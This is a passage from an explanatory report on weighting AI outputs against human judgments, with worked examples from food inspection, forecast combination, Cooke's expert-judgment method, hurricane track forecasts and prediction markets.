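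Forecasting provides some evidence that a less accurate model can be more useful than a more accurate one if it is more independent. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 113 questions about world events and looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among them. Several of the leading models made very similar forecasts. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

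Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but excluding it lowered the combined score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because another model could take its place. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the combinations on the same questions and gave no margins of error, so these differences may partly be luck.

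Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, reports a similar pattern. A statistical model trained to combine 15 language models' forecasts tended to give more weight to those with more independent errors, not to the more accurate ones. The correlation between weight and independence was 0.48, which could be chance with only 15 models. The combined forecasts were also poor, with a Brier score of 0.241, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

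### Causes of overlap and their remedies

**Shared training data.** Two AI models may have learned the same mistake from the same text, even if they come from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A tool can also share errors with people. If the food agency's vendor trained the tool on past inspectors' verdicts, it would learn to miss what inspectors miss, so the agency should ask for a tool trained on laboratory results. When the agency wants another opinion, it will usually gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as a quick chemical test, than from another model that reads the same records. It should then measure any remaining correlation on its reference cases.

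Gorbett and colleagues offer a check for language models that needs no reference cases. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check gives only a minimum estimate of shared errors, because it can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

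**The AI reads the expert's notes.** If an inspector writes "broken seal" in a consignment's record and the tool then flags the consignment, the flag may just repeat the inspector's suspicion. The agency can avoid this by running the tool on the record as it stood before the inspection. If the agency wants the tool to use the notes, it should treat the output as a combined judgment and not count the inspector's view again.

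**The expert sees the AI output first.** In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, agreement among radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI assistance. Some of that rise may have come from correcting real mistakes, but the radiologists' opinions were no longer independent of the AI or of each other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that final decisions were 85.0% accurate when a radiologist read the mammogram first and 80.8% accurate when an AI system did. The AI was the less accurate first reader, so some of its errors probably carried over into the second reader's decisions.

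The remedy is for the inspector to enter a verdict, preferably as a probability, before the software reveals the flag. The inspector can revise it afterwards. The agency uses the first entry to measure overlap and the revised one to make the decision. If this would take too long for every consignment, the agency can do it for a random sample. It can't use old records from inspectors who had already seen the flag, because it can't tell whether they reached the same conclusion independently or followed the tool.

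## Calculating the weight

If the agency has joint records for the tool and an inspector, it can take the probability of contamination directly from them, such as 59% when both flag a consignment. This stops working as the number of sources grows. Two sources that each answer yes or no produce four combinations, but six produce 64, and many of those would never occur in a trial of 400 consignments. The agency then has to calculate a weight from quantities it can measure, such as error rates and correlations. The method depends on whether the AI output is a vote, a numerical estimate or a probability.

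### Votes

Suppose the agency has to decide whether suppliers' safety plans meet the legal standard. An AI system judges this correctly 90% of the time, and each human reviewer 70% of the time. If they err independently, and a plan is as likely to pass as to fail, the most accurate rule is a weighted vote. A source that is right with probability *p* gets a weight of

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

*Ranking of weighted majority rules* credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush, who studied such decisions in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). With natural logarithms, the AI's weight is 2.20 and each reviewer's is 0.85. Two reviewers who disagree with the AI have a total weight of 1.69, so the AI's answer stands, but three have 2.54 and outvote the AI.

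The rule is equivalent to Bayesian updating, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds. When the AI passes a plan, the odds that its answer is right are 9 to 1, and each reviewer who disagrees multiplies those odds by 3/7. The answer has a 62% chance of being right after two reviewers disagree and a 41% chance after three.

All three reviewers disagree with the AI on about 6% of plans. Following them in those cases raises overall accuracy from 90% to 91%, which may not justify paying three people to read every plan.

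Weaker voters can be more useful in other groups. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, describe a group with two people who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. Following one of the two best members gives 90% accuracy, and a simple majority gives 87.7%. The weighted vote gives 92.7%, because the three weaker members affect the result only when the two stronger ones disagree.

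The exact weights often don't matter, since many sets of weights produce the same decisions. With three reviewers, the rule for the safety plans is the same for any AI accuracy from about 85% to 92%, so the agency doesn't need a larger trial to find out whether the true figure is 88% or 91%.

The simple formula needs adjusting when one answer is more likely at the outset or when a source makes one kind of error more often than the other. Both are true of contamination, so the agency can add up log odds, starting from the 10% contamination rate and using a separate likelihood ratio for each possible result.

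| Item | Log odds |
|---|---|
| Starting point (10% contaminated) | −2.20 |
| Tool flags | +2.14 |
| Tool doesn't flag | −1.79 |
| Inspector finds fault | +2.40 |
| Inspector finds nothing | −0.75 |
| Action threshold (20%) | −1.39 |

The flagged peppers that passed inspection score −2.20 + 2.14 − 0.75 = −0.81, which is above the threshold and equivalent to the 31% found earlier. An officer could do this sum on a card. The table also shows that a clean inspection is weak evidence, because this inspector misses 45% of contaminated consignments.

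Adding the scores is valid only if the errors are independent. Shapley and Grofman give an extreme counterexample with three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, although nobody knows which. If all three agree, their answer must be wrong. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters who may err together into blocs that err independently of one another, then treating each bloc as a single voter.

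The agency could do this with its three reviewers. If they err independently, their unanimous verdicts are right 93% of the time, so they can outvote an AI that is right 90% of the time. But if they all trained under the same manager, and the records show that their unanimous verdicts are right only 85% of the time, their combined weight is 1.73 and the AI's answer should stand.

### Numerical estimates

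Some outputs are quantities. Before holding the peppers, for example, the agency might want an estimate of how many days they will stay fit for sale in storage. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the standard way of combining such estimates to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, who chose the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error.

If *a* is the spread (standard deviation) of the AI's errors, *s* is the spread of the staff's errors and ρ is the correlation between them, the AI's weight is

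*w* = (*s*² − ρ*as*) / (*a*² + *s*² − 2ρ*as*),

and the staff's estimate gets the rest. The formula assumes that neither source is biased. If the AI's estimates are two days too long on average, the agency should subtract two days first.

The table shows the results when the AI's error spread is 1.0 day and the staff's is 1.5 days.

| Error correlation | AI's weight | Error spread with this weight | Error spread with equal weights |
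|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.98 | 1.19 |

At zero correlation, including the staff's estimate reduces the error spread from 1.0 day to 0.83. At a correlation of two thirds, including it makes no difference, because the staff's error then behaves like the AI's error plus some unrelated noise. If the AI's estimate is six days and the staff's is eight, the two-day gap is all noise and can't be used to tell whether six is too high or too low.

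*The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation between the errors is below the smaller error spread divided by the larger, which is 1.0/1.5 here. Otherwise, the weaker source deserves no weight. Preemptionists are therefore right about some cases, such as software that has already used everything the staff know and processed it with less noise. But greater reliability alone doesn't justify full deference. Even if the staff's error spread were 3.0 days, their estimate would deserve a weight of 0.10 if the errors were uncorrelated.

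When the correlation is above two thirds, the staff's weight becomes negative. At a correlation of 0.8, the staff tend to err in the same direction as the AI but by more, so the best estimate is beyond the AI's, in the direction away from theirs. If the AI says six days and the staff say eight, the formula gives about five and a half. An institution should be reluctant to use a negative weight. If it measured a correlation of 0.5 from 20 shared cases, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77, and the AI's best weight anywhere from 0.7 to 1.2. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which ruling out negative weights gave results at least as accurate and robust as a simple average.

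These weights are for estimating one quantity at a time. An institution that wants an average over thousands of cases can instead use prediction-powered inference, which corrects the AI's outputs with a checked sample.

### Doubt about whether the tool works at all

The likelihood ratio of 8.5 assumes that the tool performs as it did in its trial. It might not, perhaps because a supplier has changed its record format and the tool can no longer interpret the data. The agency can account for this by weighting two cases by their probability. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.8 to the tool working as validated, and 0.2 to the tool being uninformative and flagging 17.5% of consignments whether or not they are contaminated. A working tool flags the same share of consignments overall at this port, so the agency couldn't tell the two cases apart by counting flags.

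The chance of a flag is then 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 17.5% = 71.5% for a contaminated consignment, and 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 17.5% = 11.5% for a clean one.

| | Tool certainly works | 20% chance it is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Chance of contamination if flagged | 49% | 41% |
| Chance of contamination if not flagged | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Chance for the flagged peppers that passed inspection | 31% | 25% |

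The doubt moves every figure towards what the agency would believe without the tool. It doesn't change the decision about the peppers, because 25% is still above the 20% threshold. The agency should hold them unless the probability that the tool works is below about 64%. The 0.8 is partly a judgment, but staff who would put it at 0.7 or 0.9 can still agree to hold the peppers.

Doubt matters more as a tool's measured accuracy improves. Suppose a new version of the tool flags only 1% of clean consignments in its trial. Its likelihood ratio would be 85 if the agency were certain that it worked, but with the same 20% doubt it is only about 17. A perfect tool would flag every contaminated consignment and no clean ones. If *q* is the probability that the tool works and *f* is how often an uninformative version flags, the ratio for a perfect tool is

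1 + *q*/((1 − *q*)*f*) = 1 + 0.8/(0.2 × 0.175) ≈ 24.

A flag can therefore never raise the chance of contamination above about 73% at this port. If the agency destroys only consignments with at least an 80% chance of contamination, no improvement in the tool's trial results could justify destroying one on a flag alone. The agency would have to reduce the doubt, for example by checking that the tool is receiving complete records. If the doubt fell to 5%, the ceiling would rise to about 110.

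The agency also needs to be careful with the 41% when it plans for many consignments at once, because the tool works for all of them or for none. Of 175 flagged consignments, about 85 will be contaminated if the tool works and about 18 if it doesn't. The agency should not expect a count near the weighted average of about 72. Laboratory results on the first few flagged consignments would show which case is more likely, and the agency could revise the 0.8 accordingly.

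### Combining probabilities

When the AI and an officer each give a probability, the simplest method is a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool averages their log odds instead and converts the result back into a probability. Extremising goes a step further and multiplies the average log odds by a factor *d* greater than 1, which pushes the result away from 50%. For *n* sources,

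log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = (*d*/*n*) × the sum of log(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)),

where *P* is the combined probability. The table uses equal weights, and a factor of √3, or about 1.73, for extremising.

| AI | Officer | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Extremised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 60% | 70% | 71% | 83% |
| 99% | 50% | 75% | 91% | 98% |

Linear and logarithmic pools differ mainly when one source is nearly certain. The logarithmic pool treats 99% as much stronger evidence than 90%, which is appropriate if the source is well calibrated at the extremes. If an overconfident language model's "99%" is right only 80% of the time, the linear pool limits the resulting error. A single 0% also forces the logarithmic pool to 0%, since no finite log odds can outweigh it. An institution that uses a logarithmic pool should therefore correct each source's calibration and cap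 the stated probabilities, perhaps at 1% and 99%, before combining them.

Neither pool can produce a result more extreme than its most extreme input. This is a mistake when the sources have different evidence. Suppose the port's contamination rate is 10%, and the tool, using the records, and the officer, after opening the container, each put the chance of contamination at 60%. If their evidence is independent, each piece multiplies the odds by 13.5, and together they should raise the probability to 95%. If they used exactly the same evidence, the probability should stay at 60%. Extremising is a rough way of choosing a probability between 60% and 95% when nobody has measured how much the evidence overlaps.

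Ordinary extremising can also move an estimate in the wrong direction, because it treats 50% as the neutral point. If the tool and the officer both give a 30% probability of contamination, both estimates are evidence of contamination, because the usual rate is 10%. But multiplying the log odds by 1.73 lowers the combined probability to 19%, just below the agency's threshold for holding a consignment. The agency should instead measure the log odds from its 10% starting point. The same factor then raises the combined probability to 53%.

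Alur and colleagues tested several of these methods on their AI forecasting system, which makes ten separate forecasts for each question. On one set of questions, single forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.118, and the plain average of ten scored 0.114. Multiplying the log odds of that average by √3, a factor other researchers had proposed, improved the score to 0.108. Ten runs of one system share much of their evidence, so the improvement probably came mostly from correcting the system's tendency to forecast too close to 50%. A source without that tendency might need a smaller factor.

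A language model asked to read the ten forecasts and decide on a final figure scored 0.117, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. A version that could search for facts to resolve the disagreements scored 0.113, better than the average. An institution that asks an AI system to weigh its evidence should compare the result with a plain average before relying on it.

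A more ambitious approach models the overlap between sources directly. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) combines probabilities from people and machine classifiers using prior knowledge about the event and measures of each source's bias, calibration, accuracy and dependence on the others. *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) used 85 people's answers to 180 questions to test a model that allows for correlation. That model had better Brier scores than models that assumed independence, which were overconfident.

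### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Calculated weights often do worse than a simple average, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. It is a puzzle because the calculation can always produce equal weights, so it should do at least as well. Wang and colleagues report that the simple average has remained competitive since the first large forecasting competition, published in 1982. In a recent example from *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network trained to combine two standard forecasting methods beat their simple average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

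The usual explanation is that an institution has to estimate the weights, and errors in those estimates reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it. Claeskens and colleagues show this for two forecasts. When the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, the variance of the combined forecast's error rises by the variance of the weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the forecasts.

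By their formula, an estimated weight does worse than equal weights if its typical error is larger than the distance between the best weight and one half. If the AI's error spread is 1.0 days, the staff's is 1.5 days and the errors are uncorrelated, the AI's best weight is 0.69, which is 0.19 from one half. About six past cases are enough to estimate the weight that closely. If the staff's error spread were 1.1 days, the best weight would be 0.55, and the agency would need about 110 cases before an estimated weight did better than equal weights.

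Economic forecasters are usually close to the second situation. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) examined a long-running US survey of professional forecasters and found 6,648 groups of three people who had predicted economic growth for more than 40 of the same periods. In about half the groups, a plain average predicted new outcomes better than estimated weights did. The forecasters' errors had similar spreads and were highly correlated, so there was little to gain from weighting the forecasters differently.

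Elliott and Liao calculate that estimating weights for *m* forecasts from *T* past cases adds error equal to about (*m* − 1)/*T* of the error that the best weights would leave. For seven forecasts and 100 cases, that is 6%. They simulated many possible groups of seven similarly accurate forecasters with positively correlated errors, and nearly all the potential gains from better weights were smaller than the added error. With 200 cases, the added error falls to 3%, but about 90% of the potential gains were still smaller.

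Equal weights do badly when a panel contains several near-copies of the same forecast. In one of Elliott and Liao's simulations, the best policy was to average only two of six forecasts. Averaging all six gave a mean squared error of 1.69, compared with 1.58 for estimated weights and 1.53 for searching for the best subset to average. In another, where the best policy was to average five of the six, averaging all six did best of these three methods. An agency that consults one inspector and five language models with very similar errors is closer to the first simulation. It should average the models into one opinion before combining it with the inspector's, or the inspector will have only a sixth of the weight.

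Estimated weights can also work better when there is a lot of data. Wang and colleagues note that the three best methods in the M4 forecasting competition, which covered 100,000 time series, all learned from the whole collection instead of treating each series separately. Few institutions have that much data, though weather services can check enough forecasts to measure the weights directly.

Correlations are especially hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues describe studies in which weights that ignored correlation did better than weights that included it. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* proposes assuming the same correlation between every pair of experts, which leaves only one number to estimate. This method outperformed others on economic and experimental forecasts with short records.

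Ignoring correlation can do more harm when multiplying likelihood ratios than when averaging estimates. For the storage estimates, an agency that assumed no correlation when the true figure was 0.5 would give the AI a weight of 0.69 instead of 0.86. Its error spread would increase only slightly, from 0.98 to 1.01 days, although the agency would wrongly believe that the spread was 0.83. For the double flag, the same mistake raised the calculated chance of contamination from 59% to 87%. Averaging limits the harm from a wrong correlation because the result stays between the two estimates, but multiplying has no such limit.

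### Cooke's performance weights

Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which researchers have used on questions such as how disease spreads through food and water, weights experts by their performance. Cooke (2022) notes in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that an "expert" in this method can be a person, a computer code or a combination of the two, so an agency could include an AI system on the same terms as its staff.

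Each expert answers about ten calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will learn. In the version Cooke describes, the expert gives five figures for each question, such that the true answer has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being below them. The method then calculates two scores:

1. Statistical accuracy measures how well the true answers fit the stated ranges. If an expert's ranges are right, 5% of answers should fall below the lowest figure, 20% between the first two, and so on. The score is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as large as the actual one if the expert's probabilities were correct.
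2. Information measures how narrow the ranges are compared with a broad background range that is the same for all the experts.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Suppose all ten answers fall inside an officer's 90% ranges and are spread within them roughly as they should be. The officer's statistical accuracy might then be 0.82, while an AI system with five of the ten answers outside its ranges might score 0.06. Even if the AI's information score is twice the officer's, the officer gets a weight of about 0.87 and the AI about 0.13. Cooke intends statistical accuracy to dominate in this way. It can differ by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while information scores usually differ by less than a factor of three, so an AI system can't make up for poor statistical accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

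The evidence for the method is substantial but disputed. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, and performance weights beat equal weights in all but one. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of producing a single best estimate. The median of a performance-weighted combination was 58% better than a plain average of the experts' medians, and the median of an equally weighted combination was 29% better. Combining whole ranges instead of single figures therefore achieved about half of the improvement without measuring anybody's performance.

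Critics object that the comparison in the 33 studies used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours performance weighting. The real questions in such studies seldom get answers, so researchers have tried setting the weights on some of the calibration questions and testing them on the others. Cooke (2013) discusses several of these attempts in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*. Splitting ten questions in half leaves only five for setting the weights. Cooke accepts that even ten can reveal only large differences between experts, so weights based on five will be worse than the ones an institution would use.

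Cooke's results and the forecast combination puzzle are less contradictory than they seem. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. When a few members of a panel are well calibrated and most are not, the best weights are far from equal, and weights based on even a crude test can do better than a simple average. Professional economic forecasters are much more alike. An institution can tell which situation it is in only by measuring performance, even if it then decides to use equal weights.

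Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the method as fairly demanding. It is less demanding for an AI system, which can answer hundreds of calibration questions in an afternoon, though the questions are only a valid test if it hasn't already seen the answers. But the accuracy test becomes stricter as the number of questions grows. If the correct answers fit the AI's ranges exactly as well as they fit the officer's, but the agency tests the AI on 400 questions instead of ten, its score falls from 0.82 to practically zero. Cooke's remedy is to calculate both scores as if each expert had answered the smaller number of questions. Without this correction, the agency would penalise the AI for answering more questions.

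### Shrinking towards a default

An institution doesn't have to choose between trusting a short record completely and ignoring it. Shrinkage moves an estimated weight towards a default, and moves it less as the record grows. In a simple version, the agency treats the default as if it were worth *k* past cases. With *T* real cases, the weight it uses is

(*T* × estimated weight + *k* × default weight) / (*T* + *k*).

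If the estimated weight for the AI's storage estimates is 0.86, the default is 0.5 and *k* is 20, the agency would use a weight of 0.68 with 20 real cases and 0.83 with 200. Wang and colleagues describe a more elaborate Bayesian method from 1986 with the same basic structure. It starts with an assumed pattern of error spreads and correlations, then gives the observed pattern more influence as cases accumulate.

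The agency can apply the same formula to the error rates behind a likelihood ratio. In its trial, the tool caught 85% of contaminated consignments overall but only 67% of the 12 that were shellfish. If the overall rate is given the weight of 20 cases, the estimated detection rate for shellfish is 78%.

The default matters most when the record is short. Equal weights are sensible for two sources that seem about equally good. They make less sense for a new AI tool with no local record, because half the weight is a lot to give an untested source. The agency might start the tool at a weight of 0.2, or base the weight on the tool's record at a similar port. For a flag, the cautious default is a likelihood ratio of 1, which gives the flag no influence. Allowing for a 20% chance that the tool is uninformative also moves the ratio from 8.5 towards 1.

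Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, shrink weights towards defaults based on past performance and give less weight to forecasts far from the current consensus. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tested on Walmart sales and on economic forecasts. They acknowledge that an outlying forecaster may have valuable private information, which is why the past record also counts. An agency with only an AI system and one officer has to rely on their records to decide which deserves more weight, because both are equally far from their average.

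The agency also has to choose *k*, preferably before it sees how the choice would affect particular consignments. If it has enough old cases, it can calculate weights from the earlier ones using several values of *k* and keep the value that works best on the later ones. If it has too few, it can ask its staff how many real cases they would need before giving the record as much influence as the default, and use that number as *k*.

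## Track-record weights in weather and event forecasting

Forecasting is one of the few fields where an institution can weight a source by its past performance and soon find out whether the weight worked. Hurricane forecasters learn where every storm went, usually within five days of predicting it, whereas the food agency waits a week for each laboratory result and gets none for the consignments it doesn't test.

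### How the National Hurricane Center combines models

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each tropical storm or hurricane in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Each forecast gives the storm's predicted position and maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Human forecasters set these figures after consulting many computer models. Some simulate the physics of the atmosphere, and others rely on statistics from past storms. A large physics model often finishes about an hour after the official forecast is due, so forecasters use its previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

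Forecasters also consult consensus models, which combine the outputs of other models. A simple consensus is a plain average. A corrected consensus weights each model by its past performance and adjusts for its usual bias. Suppose three models place a storm 60, 80 and 130 miles east of a town. The simple consensus is 90 miles. If the third model usually places storms 40 miles too far east, a corrected consensus changes that model's 130 to 90. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 72 miles.

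The Center's best-known corrected consensus is HCCA (the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program Corrected Consensus Approach). Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared it with other models and the official forecasts for the 2025 season. In the Atlantic that season, HCCA predicted storms' tracks better than TVCA, a simple consensus, at every lead time. But over 2023–2025, TVCA was slightly better at the longer lead times. FSSE, another corrected consensus, was much worse than TVCA at five days in 2025. Even with outcomes arriving every six hours, weights based on past performance don't reliably beat a plain average.

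### DeepMind's first two seasons

The Center first used AI models in its live forecasting in 2025. The most successful was Google DeepMind's, which learned from weather records and past hurricane tracks instead of simulating the physics. Its entry in the comparison is itself an average of many runs. The table shows the average distance, in nautical miles, between the predicted and actual positions of Atlantic storms.

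| Hours ahead | DeepMind | Official forecast | HCCA | TVCA | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | **19.6** | 20.4 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 193 |
| 48 | **41.4** | 49.2 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 135 |
| 72 | **66.5** | 81.4 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 103 |
| 96 | **111.7** | 113.9 | 118.4 | 139.6 | 78 |
| 120 | 173.1 | 168.5 | **162.4** | 189.7 | 59 |

Cangialosi and colleagues say that DeepMind slightly outperformed the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. "Slightly" understates the difference, since DeepMind's average error was 15% to 18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours. At five days, both the official forecast and HCCA did better than DeepMind, but in the eastern Pacific DeepMind's five-day error was 22% smaller than the official one.

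These records provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. DeepMind's model wasn't available for the first two Atlantic storms, so its 103 three-day forecasts cover at most 11 named storms. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm also tend to have similar errors. A single storm can also change a model's record. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* reports that Hurricane Melissa alone raised the American GFS model's errors by roughly 20% to 30% at lead times of four to seven days.

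A second season has made luck a less likely explanation for the performance of DeepMind's model. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, gives results up to 6 September 2026 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's model had the best track forecasts of any publicly available model, and its lead over the official forecast reached 30% at five days.

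Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October, shows how a consensus forecast can suffer when several of its models share an error. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that the American and European physics-based systems both put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the landfall time to within a few hours. A simple average of the three would have given two thirds of the weight to the physics-based systems, which were wrong in the same direction.

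### Different weights for track and intensity

DeepMind's lead is much smaller for intensity, meaning a storm's maximum wind speed. In the 2025 Atlantic season, its average error at 48 hours was 12.3 knots, compared with 13.1 for the official forecast. At 12 hours the official forecast was better, with an error of 6.1 knots compared with 7.1. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at every lead time. Lowry reports that so far in 2026, DeepMind has roughly matched the official intensity forecast and HCCA has beaten both.

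The contrast is sharper for the AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose 2025 track forecasts were better than the official ones but whose intensity forecasts had no skill. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a baseline that uses only typical storm behaviour and the storm's recent history. An institution that already has this baseline may therefore gain nothing from a forecast with no skill.

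Local 10 attributes much of the failure to training data that were too coarse to capture a hurricane's strongest winds. The model learned to weaken storms too quickly. DeepMind avoided this by including historical hurricane intensities in its training data.

A single weight for the European model would therefore be too high for its intensity forecasts, too low for its track forecasts, or both. Older models have the same problem. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the European Centre's physics-based model had a track error of 65 nautical miles at 48 hours, compared with 191 for the baseline, but its intensity error was larger than the baseline's.

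A bad record can also come from a bias that an institution can remove. In August 2026, the European Centre introduced a correction for its AI model, which had been underestimating wind speeds. When the developers applied the correction to 2025 storms, the intensity error fell to a third of its previous size. The corrected output might therefore deserve substantial weight even though the raw output deserved almost none. It still has to perform well on new storms, and the correction does not yet cover ensembles, the sets of many runs that professional forecasters rely on more than single runs.

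### What consistency costs

Forecasters try to keep the official forecast steady as well as accurate. Local authorities may use it to decide whether to evacuate a coast, and if the predicted landfall moved 80 miles east at noon and 80 miles back at six, they might start an evacuation in the wrong place. Lowry explains that forecasters therefore prefer to adjust the forecast gradually until they are confident that a shift in the models is a real trend, even though they know this makes the forecast somewhat less accurate.

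Suppose forecasters always move halfway from their last position to the model's latest one. If the model jumps 80 miles east and then returns, the official forecast moves 40 miles east and then 20 miles back, avoiding a large reversal. If the jump was correct, the official forecast moves 40 miles, then 20, then 10, and is still 10 miles short after 18 hours. The policy therefore limits the error when a jump is noise but delays the correction when the jump is real.

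Cangialosi and colleagues measured how much forecasts for four and five days ahead changed from one to the next. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic forecast was more consistent than HCCA, TVCA and the three global models in the comparison. It was also at least about as accurate as each of them, so consistency had not yet made the Center's forecast noticeably less accurate than the others.

DeepMind's model has made the choice harder. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the model had much smaller track errors than any competitor, including the official forecast. But at first its predictions also changed far more between updates than the official forecast did.

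### Whether forecasters now underweight the best model

The weighting formula for numerical estimates gives a rough idea of how much weight DeepMind's track forecasts should get. It requires the correlation between DeepMind's errors and those of the official forecast, which the published results don't include. The correlation is probably high, since both forecasts are of the same weather and forecasters can see DeepMind's output.

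For three-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025, DeepMind's best weight in a mixture with the official forecast would have been about 0.7 if the correlation between their errors was 0.5, and 0.8 if it was 0.7. For five-day forecasts, it would have been slightly below 0.5. In 2026, DeepMind's five-day errors were 30% smaller than the official forecast's. With a lead that size, DeepMind's best weight would be about 0.8 if the correlation was 0.5, and the official forecast would get no weight if it was 0.7.

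The forecasters couldn't have known this in 2025, and even at the end of that season they had good reason to be cautious. Suppose the Center gave a new model a default weight of 0.2 and treated that default as equivalent to evidence from 20 storms. If 11 storms pointed to a weight of 0.8, shrinking that estimate toward the default would have given a weight of about 0.41.

By September 2026, the case that official track forecasts gave DeepMind too little weight was fairly strong, especially at four and five days. It isn't conclusive, because some of the gap in accuracy may result from keeping each official forecast consistent with the last. The Center could test this by averaging DeepMind's last two or three forecasts for the same time. If that average was as steady as the official forecast and still more accurate, consistency couldn't explain the gap.

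The Center could also check whether its official track usually moves in the same direction several times in a row. If it does, forecasters are reacting too slowly and could have made the whole change earlier. If DeepMind's revisions usually reverse, some smoothing would make its forecasts more accurate as well as steadier.

Even if forecasters give DeepMind's track forecasts too little weight, it would not follow that they should copy everything it produces. Between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts detected more cases of rapid strengthening than the models did. Local 10 reports that in 2025 DeepMind's ensemble was the best model for predicting rapid strengthening two or three days ahead but struggled at shorter lead times. The weight forecasters give its predictions of rapid strengthening should therefore depend on the lead time.

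### Mixing AI forecasts with market prices

Forecasts of political and economic events also get tested quickly, and prediction markets provide a strong competitor. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents, the price implies a probability of about 30%.

Alur and colleagues calculated how much weight to give their AI forecasting system when averaging its forecasts with market prices. They chose the weight that gave the lowest Brier score and tested it on questions they had not used to set it. The AI's weight was 0.87 on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, and 0.33 on questions about politics, economics and technology from more heavily traded markets.

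The second result is better evidence for giving the AI partial weight. The AI scored 0.126, the market 0.111 and the mixture 0.106, where lower is more accurate. A bank that ignored the AI because it was less accurate than the market would have lost useful information. The interval for the AI's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47, so the AI should have had some weight, but probably less than half. The 1,610 forecasts in this test came from 322 questions, each asked on five dates, so they contain less independent evidence than forecasts on 1,610 separate questions would.

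On the 76 easier questions, the AI scored 0.075 and the market 0.097. Mixing them gave 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone. The AI's weight was 0.87, with a very wide interval from 0.42 to 1. The AI also appears to have seen the market price. A version with access to prices scored 0.075, and a version without them scored 0.085. If the AI had seen the price, adding it again would count the same evidence twice, so the high weight doesn't show that the market price contained no useful information.

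Tao, Li and Fan (2026) report a less favourable result in *ForecastGym*, which tested four AI models on 144 settled market questions that opened in September 2026. The average of the models' final forecasts had a Brier score of 0.219, against 0.176 for the market. Combining that average with the market forecast also did worse than the market alone, scoring 0.189 when the AI had half the weight and 0.179 when it had a fifth.

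These results look contradictory, but the same formula accounts for both. If the AI has a weight of *w*, the mixture's Brier score is

*w* × (AI's score) + (1 − *w*) × (market's score) − *w*(1 − *w*)*D*,

where *D* is the average squared gap between the AI's probability and the market's. The best weight for the AI is

1/2 + (market's score − AI's score) / (2*D*).

A mixture can beat both sources only if *D* is larger than the difference between their scores. The published scores and weights are enough to work out *D*.

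| Questions | AI's score | Market's score | Difference | *D* | Best weight for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.87 |
| Heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.33 |
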